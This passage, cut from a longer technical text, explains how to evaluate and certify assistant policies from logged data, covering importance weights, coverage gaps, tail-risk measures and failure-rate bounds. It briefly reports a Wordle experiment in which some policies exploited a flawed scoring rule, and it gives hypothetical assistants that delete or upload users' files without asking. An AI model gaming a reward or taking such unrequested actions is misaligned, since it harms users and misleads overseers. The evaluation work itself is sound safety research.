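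Stabilising cut the typical error from 0.160 to 0.025 but left the rankings no better than chance, probably because the stabilised estimates were close to the log's average. The error figures exclude the unhelpful policy, and the other policies scored close to the old one, so any estimate near that average had a small error.

Exact weights can also give a misleading effective sample size. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the logging policy chooses uniformly among a very large number of options, while the candidate chooses one particular option about half the time. Suppose there are ten million options and the log has 10,000 records. The log then has a 99.9% chance of not containing the option the candidate chooses most. If it is missing, every record has a weight of about 0.5 and the effective sample size is 10,000, the maximum, even though the log omits half of the candidate's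 behaviour. The weights average 0.5 instead of 1, but this is the only sign of the problem, and self-normalisation removes it.

Landesberg and Narayan derive a bound that takes such gaps into account. For any set of replies that matters to the candidate, it states that

standard error ≥ σ × (α / √(βn)) × √(1 + χ²)

The candidate's replies fall in the set with probability α, and the logging policy's replies fall in it with probability β. The number of records is n, and σ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any single reply in the set. The term χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their replies within the set, and is zero if there is no difference.

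The main term follows from the size of the weights. Weighting raises the total probability of replies in the set from β to α, so their average weight must be α/β. The average of squares is at least the square of the average, so these replies contribute at least β × (α/β)² = α²/β to the mean squared weight. Multiplying α²/β by the outcome's variance, dividing by n and taking the square root gives the bound when χ² is zero.

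In the benchmark, the set contains the 90% of the candidate's replies with the highest probability per token under the candidate. Target-typicality coverage is the share of logged replies that fall in this set. It appears in the table above as "logged replies typical of the policy". Landesberg and Narayan advise against reweighting when coverage is below 70%.

Low coverage in this sense explains only a small part of the failure. For the larger model, α/√β is 0.9/√0.19, or about 2.1, but the table shows the standard error increasing 23.8 times. For the different system prompt, the figures are 1.3 and 60.5. According to the bound's formula, most of the increase comes from χ², which measures how uneven the weights are within the set. A candidate could therefore pass the 70% threshold and still be impossible to evaluate.

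The bound is also of little use for rare severe failures. If one reply in the set can never cause a failure, σ and the bound are both zero. The rare-event formula above better estimates how many records the operator needs.

### Treatment records for sepsis

Weights can collapse over several decisions in a row, even when each action comes from a short list. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied a policy that chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. A language model proposes treatments, and a separate model selects one. They evaluated the policy on the records of 500 intensive-care patients, with about ten decisions per patient.

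The effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight. About 47% of the ratios for individual decisions fell outside the researchers' limits of 1/20 and 20. A second policy, trained only to imitate the clinicians, had just 0.2% of its ratios outside those limits, but its effective sample size was still only 2.46 because small differences at each decision multiplied over a patient's stay.

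The headline result is much less precise than it looks. On a scale from −1 to 1, the doubly robust estimate was 0.88 for the new policy and 0.67 for the clinicians, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.30 for the difference. A fitted outcome model alone gave the new policy 0.69. The weighted correction added the other 0.2 or so, with an effective sample size of about two patients by the end of treatment. The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because it came from resampling patients without refitting the models. For a policy that chose treatments at random, the same method gave an estimate of −1.5, which is outside the possible range.

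Pei and colleagues report these problems and do not treat the difference as an established treatment effect. At a second hospital, they obtained acceptable weights by blending each candidate with the clinicians' estimated behaviour. The estimated improvement there was 0.06, and its interval included zero.

### Why tail measures need more overlap than means

Suppose that, with probability m, the candidate policy gives a response that never appears in the log. Even with perfect information about every other response, the weighted exceedance estimate would count no losses from the missing ones. The true probability that the loss exceeds t could therefore be up to m higher than the estimate, at every t.

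The earlier formula for CVaR integrates min{ P(loss > t) / u, 1 } over t from 0 to D. Raising the probability by at most m raises the integrand by at most m/u, so the true CVaR can exceed the estimate by up to mD/u. The true mean can exceed its estimate by up to mD. For the worst 1% (u = 0.01), the same missing share can therefore add 100 times as much to CVaR as to the mean.

Suppose a new candidate appears to have the same losses as A, but 0.5% of its behaviour is missing from the log. If every missing action caused a severe failure, with D = 100, the severe failure rate would rise from 0.02% to 0.52% and the mean loss from 0.07 to 0.57. CVaR at the worst 1% would rise from 2.98 to 52.5, and entropic risk at θ = 0.05 from 0.63 to 11.4.

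When m equals u, the missing behaviour could make up the entire worst tail. CVaR could then be anywhere up to D, so the bound gives no information. A useful bound requires m to be far smaller than u. To show that this candidate's CVaR is at most 4, for example, the operator would need a missing share below about 0.01%, or one request in 10,000.

A language model that samples without truncation gives every possible reply some probability, so m is zero in theory, but a finite log still has gaps. The next table assumes that the logarithms of the weights are roughly normal and that the log holds a million records. It treats a reply as effectively missing if the log would contain, on average, less than one reply with a weight at least as high.

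| Divergence per token (nats) | K for 500 tokens | Candidate's behaviour effectively missing | Possible addition to CVaR at the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.009% | 0.9 |
| 0.005 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 6% | Up to the maximum loss |
| 0.02 | 10 | 39% | Up to the maximum loss |
| 0.05 | 25 | 99% | Up to the maximum loss |

At 0.01 nats per token, exp(K) is only about 150, so a million records may be plenty to estimate a mean, but they still give no upper limit on CVaR at the worst 1%. Even at 0.001 nats per token, the possible addition is almost half the difference between A and B.

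### Old failures and new failures

Behaviour missing from the log can only add to a candidate's true failure rate, so the weighted estimate is on average no higher than the true rate. An operator can reject a candidate if the failures covered by the log already put it above the acceptable rate. A low estimate is much weaker evidence that the candidate is safe, because the log may not contain its failures.

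Logs are therefore better at showing that a recorded failure will become rarer. Suppose the old assistant sometimes deleted files without asking, and the operator writes a prompt that forbids this. The candidate gives those logged deletions a very low probability, so their weights are close to zero and cannot make the estimate unstable. The log is then good evidence that those particular actions will become less common.

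Suppose the same prompt leads the new assistant to upload files to a public site as a backup before asking about deletion. If the old assistant never did this, the logs contain no examples of it, so the weighted estimate of its frequency and the estimated standard error are both exactly zero.

With generated text, a new failure can also be an old one in different words. The old assistant may have told someone to take 800 mg of a drug every two hours, while the candidate recommends two 400 mg tablets every two hours. The logged reply gets a lower weight, so the estimated failure rate falls, but the user gets the same dangerous advice. To conclude that a kind of failure has become rarer, the operator needs to know that the candidate does not produce it in some other form.

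Poor overlap does not show that a candidate is harmful either. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with a small language model playing Wordle. The model chose from 156 words, so the author could calculate every probability exactly. Some candidates exploited a flawed scoring rule while getting worse at the game, and their effective sample sizes all rounded to 0.00 as a share of the log. But the best genuine improvement over the logging policy had a share of only 0.03. For a policy close to the logging policy, the score estimated from the log was 0.397, and the score in actual play was between about 0.385 and 0.401. The experiment was small and trained each policy from a single random seed, but it shows that overlap can collapse when a candidate gets better as well as when it gets worse.

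### A checklist of diagnostics

Some diagnostics use only the log, while others require the operator to generate new replies from the candidate policy and calculate their probability under the logging policy.

The tail index in the table measures how quickly large weights become rarer as their size increases. If it is below 2, the weights have infinite variance, and ordinary standard errors are meaningless. In the benchmark by Landesberg and Narayan, the raw weights had an index of 1.08 for the identical copy and between 0.13 and 0.56 for the other policies. Judge-score overlap, also in the table, compares how often the two policies receive each score, and equals 1 when the distributions match.

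| Diagnostic | Threshold | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy treated as the candidate | Every weight equals 1 | Everything the candidate does differently |
| Average weight before normalising | Within two standard errors of 1 | Missing shares smaller than the margin of error |
| Effective sample size | At least 30% of the records | Behaviour absent from the log; any problem hidden by clipping or stabilising |
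| Largest weight as a share of the total | Below 1% | High-weight replies that the log happens not to contain |
| Tail index of the weights | At least 2 | Extreme weights that have not yet appeared |
| Target-typicality coverage | At least 70% | Uneven weights within the typical set, and the 10% of the candidate's replies outside it |
| Judge-score overlap | At least 0.85 | Different replies that receive the same score |
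| Effective number of severe failures | About 40 for a relative error of 16% | Failures absent from the log |
| exp(K)/p, with K estimated from fresh replies | Well below the number of records | Small groups of requests where the candidate differs much more |
| Share of fresh replies with a weight above n | Far below u | How harmful those replies are |

Landesberg and Narayan chose the thresholds for effective sample size, tail index, typicality coverage and judge-score overlap to detect differences of about 0.02 in a mean score with roughly 5,000 records. These thresholds are too lenient for tail measures. For example, typicality coverage leaves out 10% of replies, which is ten times the worst 1% and could include every severe failure. The 1% limit on the largest weight is an example value from Chatterjee and Diaconis. Pei and colleagues allowed one patient to carry up to 10% of the weight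 at their second hospital.

The first check can also mislead when the operator had to estimate the logging probabilities. Pei and colleagues point out that comparing an estimated policy with itself always gives weights of 1, even if the estimate is wrong.

In the running example, the average weight under "always use A" has a standard error of 0.002, so the second check could detect a missing share of 0.5%, but not the 0.01% that matters for a CVaR limit of 4.

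The effective number of severe failures is the effective sample size computed only over records with a severe failure. It is more relevant than the overall effective sample size because a log can have thousands of well-weighted harmless records and only two severe failures.

The checklist leaves out the most common check, whether the estimated standard error is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any chosen tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably look acceptable, however different the two policies are. In one of their examples, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small for samples of up to a million, but the actual error showed that this was misleading. Sanz-Alonso suggests an alternative effective sample size based on the entropy of the weights, which is less sensitive to a few large values. This measure also uses only the weights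 in the log, so it cannot detect behaviour that the log does not contain.

The last two checks avoid this problem because they start from the candidate's own replies. A reply with a weight above n would outweigh the rest of the log if it appeared even once, so the log cannot represent it properly. Showing with 95% confidence that such replies make up less than 0.01% of the candidate's output takes about 30,000 fresh replies, none with a weight above n. The operator also needs a system that can score new text under the old model. When Landesberg and Narayan ran their tests, the major providers of closed models did not offer this for chat models.

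The Wordle experiment used a similar check, measuring the share of each candidate's actions that had only the minimum probability under the logging policy. The share was at most 5% for the harmless candidates, 12% for one that had simply become worse, and 15% to 16% for those that exploited the scoring rule. This is only a pattern to investigate, because the experiment did not include a harmless policy with very different habits. Even a 5% share would be five times the size of the worst 1%, which is too large for the log to put a useful upper limit on CVaR.

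## Limiting the choice to actions the log covers

In the running example, the operator chooses among five configurations and leaves the wording of each reply to the model, so no weight exceeds 5. Many other decisions can take this form, such as which model answers a request, which system prompt it receives, whether it may use a tool, or when it hands the conversation to a person. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) trains a rule for choosing among language models using only the chosen model's result, which is all an ordinary log would contain.

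### What must stay fixed

As with the five configurations, the probability of the reply cancels if the candidate changes only how the system picks options. For request x, option c and reply y, the weight is:

w = [π(c | x) × p(y | x, c)] / [π₀(c | x) × p(y | x, c)] = π(c | x) / π₀(c | x)

The length of the reply no longer matters, but each option must keep producing replies with the same probabilities as when the operator recorded the log. A configuration must therefore keep the same model weights, system prompt, sampling settings, tools, searchable documents and output filters. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a system that chooses a language model for each request and changes its pool of models only between evaluation intervals.

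An operator who rents a model may not notice when the provider updates it. If an update doubled A's severe failures, every weight would still be 5, so diagnostics based on the weights would not reveal the change. The operator should start a new log whenever the recorded model version changes.

Handing over to a person is harder to keep fixed. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) studies how to learn from historical data which cases should go to a human and which to an AI. But people's performance can depend on how many cases they receive. If the old system handed over 100 of 10,000 daily requests and the candidate would hand over 1,000, the same staff would have ten times the work, and the logged outcomes would probably be better than those under the candidate.

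A short menu still allows many policies, because the choice can depend on the request. In the earlier example, all of A's severe failures were in one language that made up 1% of traffic, while B's were spread evenly. A policy that used B for that language and A for everything else would cause about four severe failures per million requests, compared with 200 for A and 400 for B. About 200,000 records in the log match this policy. If the operator fixed the rule before looking at the log and none of those records contained a severe failure, the 95% upper limit on the policy's severe failure rate would be about 15 per million.

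### Three remedies for missing options

The log will lack some actions for some requests. Suppose the old system never allowed the file tool for requests involving shared folders, which make up 0.5% of traffic, and the candidate policy would allow it. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) compares three ways to handle such gaps.

The operator can set the candidate's probability of every unsupported action to zero and rescale the rest. The candidate would then have to work without the file tool on shared folders. This removes the bias, but it may remove the best action too. For every new request, the system must also determine which actions the logging policy could have taken, and it may have to check several past policies. This can take a lot of compute with a large model, but only a lookup for a menu with written rules.

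Another remedy is to extrapolate by predicting a loss for each unsupported action. Each prediction biases the estimate by its error times the candidate's probability of taking that action. Predicting the maximum loss is safe but often useless. For a missing 0.5%, it gives the CVaR of 52.5 found earlier. A regression model gives less extreme predictions, but the log has no outcomes to check them against. The doubly robust estimate has the same weakness, because its correction uses only logged actions.

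Finally, the operator can consider only candidate policies whose missing share is below a limit κ. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected average weight plus the missing share equals 1, so one minus the average weight estimates the missing share. Their guarantee for this estimate is too loose for tail measures. With a million records and a lowest logging probability of 1/5, it bounds the missing share only below about 0.7% at 95% confidence, even when the average weight is exactly 1, and a share that large could make up most of the worst 1%.

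When there are only a few possible actions, the operator can calculate the missing share directly. If each record lists the available actions, the missing share is the candidate policy's average probability of choosing an unavailable one.

Reweighting logged data without correcting for actions the log doesn't cover amounts to assuming those actions have zero loss. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, converted to losses between 0 and 1, a good policy has a mean loss of 0.1 and a bad one 0.7. If the log doesn't cover 60% of the bad policy's actions, and each of those has a loss of 1, reweighting omits 0.6 from the bad policy's mean loss, so both policies appear to have a mean loss of 0.1.

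Sachdeva and colleagues also compared the remedies on image-classification and credit-card datasets, which they turned into decision problems with more and more actions missing from the log. Restricting policies and the doubly robust method did well on both. Restricting actions did poorly, probably because it removed many of the best actions. When the regression model had fewer input features, the methods that relied on it became much less accurate, but restricting policies was unaffected. They therefore recommend restricting policies.

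Their experiments measured average reward, however. For a tail measure, κ would have to be so small that it would allow few unsupported actions anyway. Restricting actions is usually the better default for severe failures, because losing some benefit is easier to accept than taking an unmeasured risk.

*Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) takes extrapolation further by describing each action through its features, so that logged actions can provide evidence about a new one, such as A's system prompt combined with B's tool permissions. The method can allow for interactions between features, but this requires more from the log. Severe failures often come from interactions. For example, an assistant may be harmless with either a prompt that encourages initiative or a file tool, but with both it could delete a customer's files.

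### Bounds that assume smooth outcomes

Instead of predicting a single loss for a missing case, an operator can calculate a range. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that, for a given action, the average outcome cannot change faster than a constant L times the distance between two requests. An unsupported request x then has an average loss of at most

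min over supported requests xⱼ of { estimated loss at xⱼ + L × distance(x, xⱼ) }

The operator can also cap the result at the maximum loss. If the nearest logged request has an average loss of 0.02 and is 0.1 away, then L = 1 gives an upper limit of 0.12. The operator can use the same formula to compare actions if they can define a distance between them.

Khan and colleagues tested the bounds on one hour of article clicks from Yahoo's front page in 2009. They simulated a logging policy that never showed certain articles to some users, then evaluated four policies that sometimes did. The log had gaps for 4.3% to 16.8% of visits, depending on the policy. With L = 1, the bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than bounds that assumed only that the outcome lay between 0 and 1.

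Guarding against rare severe harm requires a much stronger assumption. With losses from 0 to 100 and a distance of 0.1, L = 1,000 allows any loss. Ruling out even one extra severe failure in 10,000 requests, which would add 0.01 to the mean loss, requires L to be at most 0.1. The log cannot establish that L is this small. The steepest change in the fitted model gives only a lower limit on L, and the true outcome may change faster where there are no data.

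Even that lower limit can rise with more data. In a test on a yeast dataset, the fitted model satisfied L = 2 in 99.5% of samples of 5,000 records, but in only 10.6% of samples of 10,000. Khan and colleagues advise working out how large L could be before the decision changes, then judging whether that value is plausible, rather than committing to one value.

An assistant's outcomes may change most sharply at the edge of what the log covers, because operators forbid actions they believe are dangerous. Similar-looking actions can also have very different effects. For example, a command that deletes one folder may differ by only a few characters from one that deletes everything above it. Describing requests or commands with more features does not necessarily help, because points in a high-dimensional space tend to be far apart, which makes the bounds loose.

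### Sharing evidence between similar sentences

Direct Sentence Off-policy Gradient (DSO) applies the idea of similarity to the replies. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) developed it to learn which of many prompts suits each user when the language model does not change. Ordinary reweighting treats every prompt as a separate action, even when two prompts lead to almost the same sentence.

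DSO instead compares how often each policy would write something near the logged sentence s:

w(s) = P(candidate writes a sentence near s) / P(logging policy writes a sentence near s)

A kernel function defines "near" by giving more weight to sentences with closer embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text. To estimate the denominator, the operator can either generate sentences from the logging policy for the same request and average their kernel weights, or train a model to predict that average. DSO then uses the weighted rewards to estimate the policy gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy to increase its average reward.

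A wider kernel makes the weights smaller and more stable, but it biases the estimate when rewards differ within a neighbourhood.

Kiyohara and colleagues tested DSO on personalised film descriptions using the MovieLens ratings dataset, with 1,000 candidate prompts and 50,000 logged records. A language model wrote the descriptions, and another model, trained on the ratings, simulated how users would respond. Over 25 trials, DSO's average improvement over descriptions written without an added prompt was about five times that of the other methods. In a separate synthetic test with 1,000 actions, DSO did better with 500 records than the others did with 8,000.

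These tests measured average appeal, and a bad film description does little harm. The method could fail badly if a harmful sentence lay close to a harmless one. Suppose both policies always answer a certain request by telling a clinic either to withhold a drug, which is safe, or to administer it, which is dangerous. The old policy gives the dangerous instruction once in 1,000 replies and the candidate once in ten. If the kernel treats the two sentences as the same, both policies assign probability 1 to that neighbourhood and every weight is 1. The candidate's estimated failure rate is then 0.1%, although its true rate is 10%. Exact weights would correct this by multiplying each logged failure by 100.

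Embeddings can place sentences with opposite meanings close together. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found a cosine similarity of 0.96, out of a maximum of 1, between an instruction to withhold a study drug and one to administer it. Reversing an instruction often changes only one word, while a faithful paraphrase can change nearly every word. A deployed check that relied on these similarities caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning. It was worst at detecting changed quantities and "must" weakened to "should". *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports similarities of 0.80 to 0.96 between "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" across three embedding models.

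A better embedding model would help. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words, the two strongest models ranked the paraphrase as more similar about 79% to 90% of the time. The test sets were small, and an error rate of about 10% to 21% would still be far higher than a failure rate of one in 5,000.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses embeddings to correct a model judge's scores on new replies from a candidate policy. It adds the judge's average error on old, human-graded replies, giving more weight to those that are close to the new ones. It doesn't need token probabilities, but it estimates a mean and relies on the judge making similar errors on similar replies. If the judge misses a dangerous new reply and the old replies closest to it are harmless, the correction won't fix the error.

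### Letting the old system write the replies

PolicyLift, from Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, also groups replies but avoids this bias. It works in three stages:

1. Train a model to sort the logged replies into a small number of codes that help predict the outcome.
2. Learn which code to use for each request, allowing only codes that the old system used with at least a minimum probability τ.
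3. Generate replies from the old system until one has the chosen code, and send that reply.

Repeated sampling preserves the mix of replies within each code. A code might contain both "withhold the drug" and "administer the drug", but the old system would still write them in the same proportions for a given request, so the code's logged failure rate remains valid. If a new model wrote the replies, the proportions could change, and so could the average outcome. Schweisthal and colleagues call this difference the deployment gap.

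The minimum probability limits both the weights and the average number of drafts needed to find a suitable reply. With τ = 5%, no weight exceeds 20, and the average is at most 20 drafts. A practical system also needs a maximum number of drafts, after which PolicyLift sends an ordinary reply from the old system.

On the same film-description benchmark, the old policy scored 0.103, PolicyLift scored 0.236 ± 0.003, and a version of DSO scored 0.268 ± 0.046. The margins are standard errors over five runs. DSO had a higher average than PolicyLift, but its scores varied much more between runs. It also used the logged prompts, which PolicyLift does not need.

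PolicyLift can only produce replies that the old system could have written. This makes it safer than training a new model to write replies, but it can't fix a failure if the old system had no better answer. PolicyLift optimizes its codes and policy for the average outcome, so an operator concerned about severe failures should count them separately under the chosen codes. The operator must also keep the old system running.

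### Tool and style choices in a health coach

The health-coaching study shows how little can be established from a small log, even when there are few actions to choose from. Seven students produced 350 conversation turns and rated 280 of them. The researchers treated the action at each turn as one of four tool choices (none, web search, running code or email) combined with a concise or detailed style, for eight options in total. They calculated the weight by multiplying a ratio for the tool by a ratio for the style.

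The estimated logging probabilities were much more accurate for style than for tools. The expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between a predicted probability and the observed frequency, was 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tools. If the model gave a tool choice a probability of 0.20 when the true value was 0.357, the record would get a weight of 5 instead of 2.8 in evaluating a policy that always made that choice. The study capped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them, but the probabilities can be wrong even when few weights reach the cap.

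The overall score combined user ratings, tool success and engagement, with weights that depended on the user's health literacy. Always using a tool had the highest overall score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), while never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). On an unweighted score that left out user ratings, never using a tool scored 0.328 and always using one scored 0.229.

The average also hid possible harm to a subgroup. For users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by about 1.4 standard deviations. Because there were only seven users across four groups, this result could reflect one or two people and justifies only further investigation.

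*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* explicitly makes no claim about long-run value. Its estimates take the earlier conversation as given, but a tool call can change what the user asks next. Average ratings fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 from turn 15 onwards, and the method cannot show whether another policy would have prevented that decline. The study also could not have measured rare harm, because at A's rate, 280 turns would contain 0.06 severe failures on average.

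### Choices an operator can vary

The table assumes that the operator logs the true probabilities and that each option keeps the same response distribution.

| Choice | Likely overlap | Failures the log can measure | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model answers | Full if the system picks at random from a fixed pool | Failures of each model in the pool | Failures of a new model or version |
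| Which system prompt to use | Full for prompts chosen at random, poor for new ones | Failures under the logged prompts | Failures caused by new wording |
| Whether to allow a tool | Good where permission varied, none where a rule fixed it | Harm from using the tool or going without it | Harm from new tools or wider permissions |
| Whether to answer or ask first | Good if both are common for similar requests | Harm from answering too early | Effects that build up over many turns |
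| When to hand over to a person | Good for borderline cases, none for cases always treated the same way | Mistakes by the assistant or staff at the logged workload | Delays and mistakes when staff receive more cases |
| Which style or code to use | Good for common styles, poor for rare ones | Failures within each style, if the old system still writes the replies | Failures introduced by a different writer |
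| New combinations of prompts and tools | None for the combination itself | None without extrapolation | Failures caused by interactions |
| Unrestricted text from a new model | Usually very poor | Some old failures that the new model avoids | New failures, and old ones in different words |

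## Selecting a policy and certifying its tail

An operator can use a log that covers a small set of actions to estimate the losses of many candidate policies at once. If the operator then chooses the candidate with the lowest estimated loss, its true loss will usually be higher than the estimate.

### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Suppose all five configurations fail severely on 0.04% of requests, as B does. A log of 100,000 records contains eight severe failures per configuration on average, but the lowest of the five counts averages about 4.9. An operator who picks the configuration with the lowest count would report a severe failure rate of about 0.024%. Each estimate is right on average before the choice, but the chosen configuration's count is lowest partly by luck, so its estimate tends to be too low, a bias called the winner's curse.

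Selecting from more candidate policies makes it easier to underestimate the severe failure rate of the one chosen. Suppose the operator divides traffic into 1,000 equal groups by topic and can choose a different configuration for each. In the million-record log, each configuration has about 200 records per group, usually with no severe failures. For each group, the operator can therefore almost always choose a configuration with no logged severe failures. The combined policy then has an estimated severe failure rate of zero, although its true rate is still 0.04%.

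Poor overlap has a similar effect. The risky-tool candidate in the clipping example has the same true severe failure rate as A, 200 per million requests. A's estimate comes from about 40 logged failures with weight 5, while the risky-tool candidate's comes from about two with weight 100. In 41% of logs, the risky-tool candidate would have at most one logged failure, so its estimated rate would be at most half the true rate. An operator who picks the lowest estimate will therefore often pick the candidate with the least evidence.

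### Ranking by a confidence bound

Pessimism means ranking candidates by an upper confidence bound on their loss instead of by their estimated loss. With five candidates and a 5% error rate, the bound derived later in this section is about 3.65 severe failures in 10,000 for A. For the risky-tool candidate, it is at least 12.4 in 10,000 even if the log contains none of that candidate's failures, so A ranks first.

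The guarantee has a short proof. Let ρ(π) be a policy's true score, ρ̂(π) its estimate and M(π) the margin of error. Suppose all the margins hold at once, π* is the best policy, and π̃ is the policy with the lowest value of ρ̂ + M. Then

ρ(π̃) ≤ ρ̂(π̃) + M(π̃) ≤ ρ̂(π*) + M(π*) ≤ ρ(π*) + 2 × M(π*)

The middle step holds because π̃ has the lowest upper bound. The chosen policy is therefore worse than the best one by at most twice the best policy's margin, however poorly the log covers the others. An operator who instead picks the policy with the lowest estimate gets a weaker guarantee, because that policy's margin replaces one of the two M(π*) terms and may be very large.

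Pessimism doesn't always change the choice. In the running example, every configuration has the same weight, so the one with the fewest logged severe failures also has the lowest upper bound on its severe failure rate. The bound still matters because it shows how high the chosen configuration's true rate could be.

### Pessimistic selection for tail measures

Jin and colleagues showed in 2025 that pessimistic selection works for mean rewards even when the log covers only the best policy well. Wan and colleagues extend this result to every Lipschitz risk measure, including CVaR and entropic risk. They assume known logging probabilities and candidate policies that always take the same action on a given request. Their algorithm, restated here for losses, has three steps.

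1. Estimate each candidate's loss distribution. Where the old system would never have taken the candidate's action, assume the maximum loss.
2. Calculate an error R(π) that holds for every candidate at once.
3. Choose the candidate with the lowest ρ̂(π) + L × R(π), where L is the measure's Lipschitz constant.

The first step is to fill in the distribution's missing probabilities by assuming the worst case. Wan and colleagues point out that any value between 0 and 1 for these probabilities would give much the same guarantee, but the choice affects which policies are selected. Assuming the maximum loss favours policies close to the old one, while assuming no loss favours policies that try new actions.

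For the capped importance-weighted estimate, the error is

R(π) = (σ + 2) × √{ (8/n) × [log(20/δ) + d × log(nk²)] } + r

r is the share of unsupported records, meaning those where the old system could not have taken the candidate's action, k is the number of actions, and δ is the permitted error rate. To find σ, the operator divides 1 by the logging probability of the candidate's action, squares the result, averages over all records (counting unsupported ones as zero) and takes the square root.

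The Natarajan dimension, d, measures how flexible the set of candidate policies is. It is the largest number of requests that can each be given two actions such that, for every way of choosing one action per request, some policy in the set makes those choices. It is 1 for the five policies "always use A" to "always use E", and 1,000 for the policies that choose separately for each of 1,000 groups. On n logged requests, a set with dimension d can produce at most (nk²)^d different sequences of actions. Dividing the permitted error among that many sequences adds d × log(nk²) to the formula, so the bound covers even infinitely many policies if d is finite.

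The score includes the missing share twice. For the earlier candidate with 0.5% of its behaviour missing, the worst-case completion already gives a CVaR of 52.5. The term L × r adds another 50, for a total of 102.5, which exceeds the maximum loss of 100. An upper bound on a monotone measure doesn't need this term, because the completion already assigns the maximum loss to the missing behaviour.

Wan and colleagues also give a doubly robust version that uses a model's predictions for the missing actions. Its error bound replaces r with the model's error on those actions, which cannot be measured from the log.

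If the old system took the best policy's action with probability at least β on every request, the chosen policy's excess loss is at most a constant times

L × √{ d × log(nk²) × log(20/δ) / (nβ) }

Other policies may have no overlap at all. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many records. Wan and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. Huang and colleagues had already proved a similar lower limit, which depends on the average squared weight, for estimating a whole loss distribution. The hard cases in Wan and colleagues' proof have yes/no outcomes with probabilities near one half, so they don't represent rare failures.

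The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. In the running example, the paper's formula gives R = 0.095 for each of the five configurations, which makes the margin 9.5 for the mean loss and 950 for CVaR at the worst 1%. Neither margin is useful, because A's mean loss is 0.07 and no loss exceeds 100. The margins are the same for all five configurations, so the algorithm would pick the one with the lowest estimate.

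### Whether tail measures need more data

The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for both the mean and Lipschitz risk measures such as CVaR. In that sense, Lipschitz risk measures have "no additional statistical cost" compared with the mean, as Wan and colleagues conclude. But CVaR's Lipschitz constant is 1/u times the mean's, so its margin is 100 times as wide at u = 1% and 1,000 times as wide at 0.1%. Matching the mean's margin at u = 1% would take 10,000 times as many records.

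The difference comes only partly from the loose proof, since the margins calculated separately for A earlier also differ by a factor of about 100. An operator's fixed tolerance in loss units is therefore much harder to meet, but ranking A and B is no harder, because the gap between them grows as well.

### Deriving a bound on severe failures

To approve a policy, the operator can bound its severe failure rate directly, without a margin for the whole loss distribution. Let G be the candidate's true probability of a loss above t. Each record contributes

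zᵢ = wᵢ × 1{ℓᵢ > t}

The average of these values is the exceedance estimate Ĝ introduced earlier. Each value lies between 0 and the largest possible weight, W. Let V be their true variance. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, shows that with probability at least 1 − α/2,

G ≤ Ĝ + √(2Vh/n) + Wh/(3n), where h = log(2/α)

The operator doesn't know V but can calculate the sample variance S². Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009 that, also with probability at least 1 − α/2,

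√V ≤ S + W × √{ 2h/(n − 1) }

Substituting this into the first inequality adds a term of about 2Wh/n. Together with Wh/(3n), it comes to at most 7Wh/(3(n − 1)). This gives the empirical-Bernstein bound:

G ≤ Ĝ + √(2S²h/n) + 7Wh / (3(n − 1))

The first error term reflects how much the weighted failures vary. The second allows for a heavily weighted failure that the log may not contain. With J candidates and a total error rate of δ, the operator sets α = δ/J, so h = log(2J/δ). All J bounds then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the operator can use the same log to choose among the candidates.

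### Certifying A and B

Suppose the operator allows at most 5 severe failures in 10,000 requests and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a candidate. With five candidates, h = log(200), or about 5.3. The table assumes that the million-record log contains the expected number of failures.

| Per 10,000 requests | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated severe failures | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Variance term | 1.03 | 1.46 |
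| Largest-weight term | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Upper bound | 3.65 | 6.07 |
| Result | Certified | Inconclusive |

A meets the limit and would have met it even with 62 logged severe failures instead of 40. B's result is inconclusive because the log is too small to show that its true rate, 4 in 10,000, is within the limit. If B's observed rate stayed the same, certifying it would take about 3.2 million records. A, which is further below the limit, would need about 430,000.

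By the earlier formula, the bound on A also limits A's CVaR at the worst 1% to 1 + 9,900 × 0.000365, or about 4.6. Without a maximum loss, the certificate would limit how often severe failures happen but not how bad they are.

Because each candidate always uses one configuration, the number of severe failures among A's 200,000 records follows a binomial distribution, which allows a tighter bound. With the permitted error again divided among the five candidates, the exact binomial bound is 2.87 in 10,000 for A and 5.17 in 10,000 for B. B's bound is slightly above the limit, and about 1.3 million records would be enough to certify B at the same observed rate. The operator has to choose the method beforehand, because trying several and accepting any pass would require dividing the permitted error among the methods as well.

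### What makes certification expensive

In *Coverage Cliffs*, Bourigault and Bourigault work out how large a log has to be to find and certify a safe candidate. Let u be the allowed failure rate and γ the gap between u and the safe candidate's true rate. The number of records needed is of order

W × u × log(J/δ) / γ²

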